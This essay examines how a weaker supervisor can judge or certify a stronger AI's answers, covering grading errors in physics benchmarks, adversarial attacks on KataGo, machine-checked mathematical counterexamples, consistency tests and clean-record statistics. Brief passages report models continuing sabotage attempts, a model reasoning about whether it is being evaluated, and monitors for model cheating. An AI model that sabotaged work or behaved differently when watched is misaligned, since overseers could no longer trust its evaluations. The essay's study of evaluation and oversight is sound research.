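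A student used as a second reviewer of its own work may agree with itself without being reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a certain property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. Ten models are too few to establish a general law, and the study didn't measure how often each model would catch these mistakes on review. But a supervisor that chose the student that found the fewest faults in its own work could have chosen one of the more error-prone models.

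Who selects the evidence the supervisor sees also matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which a weaker judge questioned a single adviser or listened to two who argued for opposite answers. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser when that adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

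### When the supervisor is wrong

A supervisor can also reject answers that are right. If it wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the student's correct answers, the expected number of rejections is

$$n\,[\,e\,d + (1-e)\,f\,].$$

Suppose a student makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and its supervisor rejects half of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. The supervisor then rejects about 10 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. If the student halves its errors, rejections fall only from about 30 to 25, and about 20 of those 25 are correct answers. The number of rejections therefore depends less on the student's error rate as the student improves.

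Experts in theoretical physics have already made such mistakes when grading a strong model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. When they consulted the specialists again, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

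Several of Astra's correct answers would have stayed on its record as verified mistakes if nobody had reopened these cases. They were reclassified as verified corrections because the specialists could repeat the calculations. A supervisor unable to repeat the calculations would have known only that the two answers differed.

Astra failed on one of the 50 problems, while several of the specialists' original solutions were wrong. If the corrected solutions are right, Astra made fewer errors than its supervisors did on their first attempts, and errors that both made would not change that. This certifies superiority only over the solutions as first submitted, because the specialists weren't competing with Astra and might have found their own errors if they had checked more carefully.

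A larger audit suggests that mistaken refutations are common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks, with these results:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flawed question or reference solution | 194 |
| Correct answer that the grader marked wrong | 95 |
| Genuine error by the model | 19 |

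Only 6% of the apparent errors were clearly the model's fault. The model wasn't necessarily right in the other 94%, since some of the flawed questions were too ambiguous to have a single right answer. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. A strong model rarely fails a sound question every time, so this selection made flawed questions more common in the sample. It also excluded wrong answers that the grader had marked right.

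Mistaken refutations can change which model looks better. On PHYBench, one of the six benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, but most of this gap came from the grading. The grader compared the form of mathematical expressions, so it gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ when the reference solution was $\sqrt6\,P/18$, although the two are equal. After Ansari and colleagues replaced the grader and removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.9%. They removed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which may have favored it, but these were just 13 of the 100 questions, too few to explain the whole 20-point gap.

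### Superhuman Go programs

A real mistake that anyone can verify may still be weak evidence of which player is better. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, a superhuman setting, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million.

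The opponent plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position in which KataGo fails to detect that a large group of its own stones is about to be captured. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human player would avoid the blunder. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from records of the games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

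An amateur can therefore do better than KataGo against this opponent and still lose to KataGo in ordinary play. The opponent creates a situation that KataGo handles badly, so the 97.3% is not KataGo's error rate in normal games. Like the contradictions in chess engines, these blunders don't show that people play better in ordinary games. But KataGo may not be the better player if the games that matter include opponents who know the weakness.

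KataGo also shows that a mistake can be easy to recognize but hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Detection power is the product of the chance that a test triggers the error and the chance that the supervisor then recognizes it. In Wen's experiment, the chance of recognition fell. For KataGo, recognition was likely, but the chance of triggering the error was close to zero until someone searched for weaknesses systematically.

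KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a version trained this way, even when KataGo did very little search. But after the opponent trained further against such versions, it won 47% of 400 games, with KataGo searching about 4,000 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later repairs. They examined a version of KataGo with more of the same training, and put another version through nine rounds in which one program learned to attack and the other to defend. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, to see whether the old type had caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each program.

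| Program | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with more training on the weakness (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program against a different new opponent | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and opponent, with more search | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

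The repairs made the programs harder to beat, and some attacks failed once the program searched enough, as the 4% shows. But every program still lost often to at least one new opponent, and all the opponents in the table exploited variations of the original weakness. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variations no harder to defend against than the original. After nine rounds, the program usually beat the earlier opponents it had trained against, but it did not learn the general lesson that amateurs learn easily.

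A supervisor who retested KataGo only with the original opponent would have thought the first repair worked. The repair reduced the number of errors this test could trigger much more than it reduced the underlying weakness. Researchers had to train a new opponent against the repaired program to discover that the weakness remained.

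## Problems where a correct answer can be checked by a weaker party

A supervisor that can only find mistakes can't tell whether the answers it fails to refute are correct. If it can also confirm some correct answers, it can count the student's successes as well as its failures. Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 20 yes/no questions. The supervisor confirms 8 of the student's answers, refutes 5 and can't settle the other 7. The student is then right on between 8 and 15 of the 20. It needs 11 to be superior, so confirming three more of its answers would certify its superiority, and refuting five more would rule it out.

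The student won 8 of the 13 settled questions, but the remaining 7 aren't a random sample, so we can't assume it got about 4 of those right too. If the student can prove every answer it gets right, its answers without a proof are all wrong, and its total stays at 8. If the supervisor finds mistakes easily but rarely recognizes a correct answer, most of the 7 may be right.

### Two recent cases from mathematics

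Mathematical answers are often much harder to find than to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. If a map's Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map is reversible in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole.

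In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X. He had found it with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reports in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map is

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that $F$ is reversible. But $F$ sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone can confirm this by substitution. At the second point, for example, the last line gives $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$.

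The mathematician Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map. A general map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, while its determinant has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which have to vanish. (Tao gives 120 for the first number, which counts only one of the map's three components, and 1,299 for the second, which is a slip.) Checking the finished map is so much easier that Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their independent computer verification to the day of the announcement.

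A student that answered "true" would have needed a proof that covers every map, because no single example could have supported its answer. Some counterexamples need a proof too, such as the one for the invariant subspace problem. This problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (ordinary space, with its lengths and angles, extended to infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. In December 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. A supervisor can't confirm this by trying subspaces one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

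The proof is five pages long and is also written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The program applies fixed rules and doesn't need to be able to find a proof. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reported the next day that the machine check had succeeded. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, describes rebuilding the Lean proof from scratch. The audit found no missing steps and no assumptions beyond three standard axioms, and the proof passed three separate checking programs.

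### What such a check covers

A proof checker shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read the statement to see whether it means what people intended. Here, the danger was confusing Hilbert spaces with Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. Mathematicians had counterexamples for Banach spaces long before 2026, so a Lean proof about Banach spaces would have passed the same three programs without solving the open problem. Go Check Yourself therefore traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

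Mistakes of this kind are easy to make outside mathematics too. Suppose a supervisor wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list is useless, but it would have a valid proof. The supervisor forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. A supervisor that trusts the checking program needs to understand only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, not the whole proof.

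A check also covers only the answer being checked. Alpöge's map disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open. If Fable 5 now gave the answer that the conjecture is true in two dimensions, its earlier success would not prove that answer correct. In a comparison with a supervisor, the counterexample counts as one verified correction, but it does not show how many wrong answers the model gave to other problems, since people rarely report failed attempts.

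### When only one set of answers is consistent

Consistency checks usually prove little because many answer keys pass them. For instance, if a check only requires each statement and its negation to get opposite labels, the statements themselves can be labeled in any way. But if only one answer key can pass, a student that passes has every answer right.

A supervisor that can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still check a completed grid by confirming that the student kept the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. If the puzzle has only one solution, a grid that passes is correct in all 81 cells. Someone has to establish beforehand that there is only one solution, because finding a valid grid doesn't rule out others.

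The printed digits in a Sudoku serve as trusted labels, and without them the rules can't establish that a completed grid is the right one. Suppose a student takes the correct grid and replaces every 1 with a 2, every 2 with a 3, and so on, with 9 becoming 1. Every cell is now wrong, but all 27 rows, columns and boxes still pass, so a checker can detect the error only by comparing the grid with the printed digits.

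The number of labels a supervisor needs depends on how many answer keys satisfy the rules. In the worst case, a yes/no label rules out no more than half of them, so choosing among 1,024 possible keys can take ten or more labels. If a student passes most of the checks, the supervisor also needs to know whether nearly consistent answers are nearly correct. Mathematicians have proved how closely consistency and correctness are related for one well-studied kind of question.

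### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for programs meant to compute a given function. As Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, a program that passes can be used to correct its own remaining errors.

Imagine a lamp and $n$ switches, some of which control it. Flipping a switch that controls the lamp turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. The other switches do nothing. For every set of switches, the student has to say whether flipping them all changes the lamp. We can write a set as a string $x$ of $n$ bits, with a 1 for each switch in the set, and the student's answer as $f(x)$, which is 1 for "change" and 0 for "no change". Flipping a switch twice has no effect, so let $x+y$ be the set of switches that are in $x$ or $y$ but not in both. We add answers in the same way, with $1+1=0$. The correct answers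 then satisfy

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y).$$

Functions that always satisfy this rule are called linear. There are $2^n$ of them, one for each set of switches that could control the lamp.

The linearity test picks $x$ and $y$ at random, asks the student about $x$, $y$ and $x+y$, and checks that the first two answers sum to the third. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that if a student passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, its answers match some linear function on at least a $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of all questions.

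For the proof, write "no change" as $+1$ and "change" as $-1$, and call the student's answers in this form $F(x)$. For each set $S$ of switches that might control the lamp, let $\chi_S(x)$ be the answers that would then be correct, and let $c_S$ be the average of $F(x)\chi_S(x)$. If the student differs from $\chi_S$ on a share $\delta_S$ of the questions, then $c_S = 1 - 2\delta_S$. The functions $\chi_S$ behave like perpendicular axes and $F$ like an arrow of length 1, so the squares of all the $c_S$ add up to 1. The student passes a test exactly when $F(x)F(y)F(x+y) = 1$, and the average of this product is the sum of the cubes $c_S^3$. The probability of passing is therefore $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sum_S c_S^3$. If this is at least $1-\varepsilon$,

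$$1 - 2\varepsilon \;\le\; \sum_S c_S^3 \;\le\; \max_S c_S \cdot \sum_S c_S^2 \;=\; \max_S c_S.$$

So for some $S$, $1-2\delta_S$ is at least $1-2\varepsilon$, which means that $\delta_S$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

For most consistency checks, we don't know how likely they are to expose a student that makes many errors, but here the theorem gives a minimum probability. A student that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of the questions has a more than 1% chance of failing each random test, so it has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 tests in a row. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives this as an example of a common theme in the study of such tests, that violating the overall property forces many small violations that a random test can find.

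The student may still have the wrong linear function. If it always answers "no change", it passes every test, because those answers would be correct if no switch controlled the lamp. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all questions. A student that passes nearly every test is therefore right either nearly all the time or only about half the time, and the test doesn't show which.

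The supervisor can get trusted labels by flipping each of the $n$ switches by itself and watching the lamp. These $n$ labels show which switches control the lamp, and therefore determine all $2^n$ answers. With 20 switches, 20 labels determine the answers to 1,048,576 questions.

A student that is close to the right function may still be wrong on a few questions, possibly the ones that matter most. To correct its answer to $x$, we can pick a random $y$ and compute $f(y) + f(x+y)$ instead. Since $y$ and $x+y$ are each equally likely to be any question, the student gets each wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It therefore gets both right with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$, in which case the sum of the two answers is the correct answer to $x$.

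Suppose there are three switches, the first and third control the lamp, and the student is wrong only about flipping the first two together. This error makes it fail 18 of the 64 possible tests. To correct it, we might pick the second and third switches as $y$, which makes $x+y$ the first and third. The student correctly says that flipping $y$ changes the lamp and flipping $x+y$ doesn't, so the corrected answer is "change". Six of the eight possible choices of $y$ give the correct answer, and the other two reuse the student's wrong answer.

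Lecture notes from MIT recommend repeating the correction with several random choices of $y$ and taking the most common result. If the student is wrong on 1% of all questions, each correction fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority result of five corrections is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. This works for every question, including those the student always gets wrong.

With $n$ labels, though, the supervisor can work out every answer itself and doesn't need the student. It needs fewer labels to decide whether to trust the student's corrected answers. If those answers come from the wrong linear function, each label for a random question has a 50% chance of revealing it. A wrong function would match seven such labels less than 1% of the time, whether there are 20 switches or 1,000.

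This requires knowing that the correct answers are linear. If the lamp changed only when someone flipped two particular switches together, the correct answers would not be linear. A student that gave them would fail some of the tests, while one that always answered "no change" would still pass them all.

### Models that prove their own answers

In most fields, a supervisor can't rely on such a simple rule. It can instead ask the student to prove each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to convince a *verifier*, a simple program that someone has written for one kind of question. The verifier may ask the model follow-up questions before it accepts or rejects an answer. It must meet two conditions:

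- **Completeness:** for every question, there is a way to convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** the verifier accepts a wrong answer with a probability of at most $s$, whatever the question and however capable the model that defends it.

If a model convinces the verifier on a share $\beta$ of random questions, at least a share $\beta - s$ of its answers must be correct. Measuring $\beta$ requires no labels, so $\beta - s$ is a label-free lower bound on the model's accuracy. The student is certified as more accurate than its supervisor if its lower bound is higher than an upper bound on the supervisor's accuracy.

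Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a model can supply the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that $-1 \times 84 + 3 \times 30 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. No such proof exists for a wrong answer, so $s$ is zero.

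The researchers trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Training | Correct | Proved | Share of unproved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% | 5% |
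| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 35% |

The second model was almost always right but could prove only about three-fifths of its answers. A supervisor that treated every unproved answer as a mistake would have misjudged 97% of them. The last model proved nearly all of its correct answers, so a missing proof was a much stronger sign of a mistake.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but not that this helps with questions beyond the supervisor's ability, since an ordinary computer can easily find greatest common divisors. Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. Their method of rewarding accepted proofs has since become widely used as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The published version of the paper, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), is named for its two kinds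 of guarantee. Soundness holds for every question, but the share of answers a model can prove is an average and may fall when the questions change.

For many questions, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier. A forecast of next year's election, for example, can't come with a proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers instead, but *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model used as a verifier may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones when a question is near the limit of its ability. Nobody can prove that $s$ is small for a learned verifier, and estimating it takes labels. If a model convinces the verifier on 60% of questions, at least 55% of its answers are right when $s$ is 5%, but the guarantee falls to 20% when $s$ is 40%.

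### Proofs about a whole model

A developer can also try to prove a model's overall accuracy rather than the correctness of individual answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can verify this accuracy without trusting the developer. In the simplest version, the auditor draws a random sample of questions, the developer reports which of the model's answers are right, and the auditor checks some of these reports at random. If the developer has falsified 1% of 10,000 reports, an auditor who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

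The method reduces the number of labels the auditor needs, but the auditor still has to judge 300 answers correctly, and the method doesn't make any of them easier to judge. The method also becomes less precise if the developer and auditor judge answers differently. If their judgments differ by 3 percentage points on average, the method works only if the smallest error the auditor needs to detect is more than 6 points larger than the largest error it tolerates.

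*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) compares two models directly with the help of two competing advisers, at least one of whom is honest and can find the correct answers. The supervisor draws random questions on which the models disagree and asks both advisers for the correct answers. If their reports match, it can use them, because one of the advisers is honest. If the reports differ, it obtains a trusted label for one disputed question to find out which adviser gave a false report, then takes the other answers from the honest adviser. It then picks the model that made fewer errors.

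The supervisor therefore needs only one label, even if finding it takes an expensive laboratory experiment. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most the better model's multiplied by a factor slightly above 1, and the supervisor can bring that factor as close to 1 as it likes by asking about more questions. With only one adviser, the same precision would require labels for almost every possible question. However, the advisers may need enormous computing power, because the questions on which the models differ can be very rare. The guarantee also fails if both advisers are wrong in the same way, because their reports then match and the supervisor never obtains the label that would have exposed the error.

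## How one-sided evidence can support a case for trust

For most questions, nobody has a sound verifier or two competing advisers. A supervisor can usually collect only a *clean record*, a series of tests in which it found no error. A clean record supports the student only to the extent that the same tests would probably have revealed an error by a worse student.

### Would a worse student have passed?

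The philosopher Deborah Mayo made this condition central to her account of evidence and calls it severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains that passing gives no warrant for a claim if the test would probably have passed it even if it were false.

For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether language models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview in 7%, but Opus 4.7 never did. A model that behaves like Opus 4.6 has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests of this kind, so 100 passes would be good evidence that Opus 4.7 does better than Opus 4.6. Ten passes would not be good evidence, because a model like Opus 4.6 would pass all ten 74% of the time.

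Bayesian statisticians express the same idea as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{superior} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not superior} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{superior})}{P(\text{not superior})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{superior})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not superior})}$$

If 90% of superior students would pass a test and 30% of the others would, a pass triples the odds that the student is superior. If 85% of the others would pass, the odds barely change. For single answers to the financial exam questions, the corresponding factor was about 1.5. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) uses a similar ratio to measure how well a test discriminates, but adds that one number can't show which error the test probes.

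Both versions need the probability that a student that isn't superior would pass, but this depends on how the student errs. A careless student would contradict itself often and fail, while one that misapplies the same rule every time might pass everything. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) points out that Mayo's definition gives no general way to combine all the ways a claim can be false into one probability, unless we weight them, as a Bayesian prior does.

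*Error and Inference* (2011), a Bayesian's response to Mayo, objects that her definition also assumes a gap between a claim and its negation. Superiority has no such gap. A student that makes one more error than its supervisor will pass a test nearly as often as a student that makes one fewer, so no practical test is severe for the bare claim that the student is better. Mayo gets around this by computing the severity of many specific claims, such as "the error rate is below 1%", and seeing which the data warrant.

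She also judges the whole testing procedure, including the parts nobody reported, as *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) describes. Suppose a developer trains 60 students, none of them superior, and each has a 5% chance of passing. There is a 95% chance that at least one will pass. If the developer presents only that student, its record looks as good as if it had been the only candidate. A Bayesian would also discount that student's pass, because 59 failures out of 60 suggest that this developer rarely produces good students, which lowers the prior odds for the one that passed.

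### From a clean record to an error rate

Suppose a student answers 3,000 randomly chosen pairs of related questions and no pair fails its consistency check. If it violated a share $v$ of all such checks, the probability of this record would be $(1-v)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$v = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

A student with a violation rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every check, so 0.1% is a 95% upper bound on the student's violation rate. When a student passes all $n$ checks and $n$ is large, the bound is about $3/n$.

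The 0.1% bound applies to violations, not errors. Let $e$ be the share of pairs in which the student gets at least one answer wrong, and let the detection power $d$ be the probability that such a pair fails the check. The violation rate is then $v = e \times d$, so the upper bound on $e$ is 0.1% divided by $d$.

| Detection power | Upper bound on pairs with an error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
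| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| Unknown | None |

If we know nothing about the power, it could be 0.1% or less, and then even a student that is wrong on every pair could have this record. More checks don't help, because an unknown power can always be lower still.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose the 3,000 checks are 100 questions, each worded 30 ways, and the student passes or fails all the wordings of a question together. It has then passed only 100 independent tests, and the bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 3%.

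The sample must also resemble the questions people will ask. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user would therefore see an error rate of about 9% or 45%, depending on which set their questions resemble. For this reason, Zhao wants claims about reliability to name the users, the version of the model and what counts as a failure. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a customer-support model only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes. Meeting that requirement takes 119 independent conversations in which the judge finds no serious failure if it recognizes every one, and 239 if it recognizes half.

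A clean record is even weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one of the tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

### Estimating detection power

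An evaluator can estimate detection power by planting errors. If the evaluator hides 50 wrong answers among the student's answers and reviewers find 20, the reviewers' detection power is about 40%. With 3,000 clean reviews, the bound on the error rate is then 0.25%. But 50 planted errors are a small sample, so the power could plausibly be as low as 28%, which would raise the bound to 0.36%.

A larger problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 8% of the student's own, the true bound is ten times the one they calculate. Wen and colleagues tested a detector of flawed programs that failed in this way. Real errors that people have already noticed are a biased sample too. When UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating by models, it estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples that people had identified by hand. It treats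 the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

The other method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then makes a second catch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch presumably contains about half of all the fish.

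Two reviewers can count errors the same way. Suppose the first finds 12 mistakes and the second 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection power of one half. Ten mistakes would then be half of the total, so there are about

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

mistakes in all. Together the reviewers found 16 of them, and about 4 remain. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many defects an inspection missed.

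The formula works if the reviewers search independently and every mistake is equally easy to find. Mistakes that neither reviewer can recognize never enter the calculation. If the student made 30 such mistakes in addition to the estimated 20, the estimate would still be 20, although the true number would be 50. Reviewers who tend to notice the same obvious mistakes also have a larger overlap, which lowers the estimate. Two language models with similar training are likely to share this tendency.

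False alarms make the estimate too high instead. Ecologists who identify animals by their genes sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost" animal, which they never catch again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ghosts add to the count but not to the overlap. If each of the two reviewers had reported 4 mistakes that didn't exist, removing them would leave counts of 8 and 6, still with 6 in common, and the estimate would fall from 20 to 8.

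Capture-recapture can't estimate how many mistakes two reviewers missed if neither found any, because the method relies on the overlap between their findings. An evaluator could measure how often the reviewers catch mistakes using an earlier student that made visible ones, but training can change how visible a student's mistakes are.

### When the supervisor fails the checks

Nobody needs a precise estimate of detection power if the supervisor has done badly enough. Suppose the supervisor answers the same 3,000 pairs and fails 490 of the checks. Each failed pair contains at least one error, whatever the power of the check, so we can be 95% confident that at least 15% of the supervisor's pairs contain an error. The student's bound is 0.1% divided by its detection power, which is below 15% as soon as that power exceeds about 0.7%. By this measure, the student is then better. (Each bound can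 fail 5% of the time, so the two together hold at least 90% of the time.)

The measure counts pairs with an error, while superiority depends on the number of errors. The student could be wrong twice in each of its bad pairs and the supervisor only once in each of its own. To be safe, we have to double the student's bound, which raises the required power to about 1.3%.

The student's clean record can't show that the check reaches either threshold, even though both are below the 17% of wrong answers it caught on the financial dataset where it did worst. For a negation pair, the check catches every contradiction and nothing else, so its power is the share of bad pairs in which the student contradicts itself. The required 0.7% therefore means that at least one in 150 of the student's bad pairs would contain a contradiction. If all the student's errors are consistent, as they may be after training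 for consistency, the check's power is zero and the student's record looks the same as that of a student with no errors.

The supervisor's contradictions are more useful when we look only at the pairs that contain them. If all 490 failed pairs are negation pairs, the supervisor made one error in each, or 490 in total. A consistent student that is right on $r$ of these pairs makes $2(490-r)$ errors, so it makes fewer errors than the supervisor if it is right on more than half the pairs ($r \ge 246$).

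This requirement is modest, but a student may not meet it. Statements on which the supervisor contradicts itself may be unusually difficult or misleading, and a student with a common misconception could be wrong on most of them. A few dozen trusted labels from these pairs would usually be enough to check whether the student meets the requirement, unless it is right about half the time.

Extending the conclusion to all 3,000 pairs requires more evidence. The student and supervisor are both consistent on the other 2,510. Suppose they agree on 2,300 of these and give opposite answers on 210. They make the same number of errors on the pairs where they agree, but on each of the 210, one makes two errors and the other none. If the student were wrong on all 210, it would make 420 more errors there than the supervisor, and it would need to be right on at least 456 of the 490 pairs to make fewer errors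 overall. If it were right on half of the 210, 246 of the 490 would again be enough.

### Removing reasons for doubt

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they justify confidence in a system that has not yet failed. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) base one approach, *eliminative argumentation*, on an idea of Francis Bacon's. In this approach, confidence in a claim grows only as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them. A successful test adds no confidence until someone explains which doubt it removes.

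Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. One piece of evidence is that experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity. There are two doubts about this evidence, since the experts may have reviewed an old design or reviewed it poorly. Another piece of evidence is that the logs of a user trial show no mistakes. This raises four more doubts, since the logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions may have been unusual. The engineers remove four of these six doubts and write their confidence as 4|6, which is read as "four out of six" and is not a probability of two-thirds. Goodenough and colleagues care mostly about the two remaining doubts.

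An evaluator could treat a student's 3,000 clean checks in the same way.

| Reason for doubt | Evidence that could remove it |
|---|---|
| The answers came from an older version of the student | Records that identify the version |
| The developer trained or selected the student with these checks | New checks that played no part in development |
| The questions differ from those people will ask | A random sample of real questions |
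| The checks rarely catch this student's errors | Planted errors that resemble its real ones |
| The student's wrong answers are consistent | Trusted labels |

An evaluator who has removed the first three of the five doubts can report 3|5 and still know almost nothing about the student's error rate. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence grows with each doubt removed. The count also depends on how hard the evaluator looked for doubts, since someone who thinks of only three and removes them all can report 3|3. The list is still useful because it shows others what evidence is missing.

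### Pessimistic priors

*Conservative Bayesian inference* produces a probability instead of a list. Safety engineers developed it for software that has never failed in testing. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. As *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes, an assessor using the conservative method states only the partial beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the method then uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

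*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system has no faults. The assessor wants to know whether it fails on at most one demand in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that the other 30% belongs to systems that fail only slightly more often than this, because they are the hardest of the bad systems to expose. If the tests are independent, then after $n$ of them without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

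$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3\,(1-0.0001)^n}.$$

Confidence reaches 95% after about 21,000 tests. If the tests might all be repeats of one another, confidence stays at about 70% however many there are, because a bad system that passes the first test would pass all its repeats.

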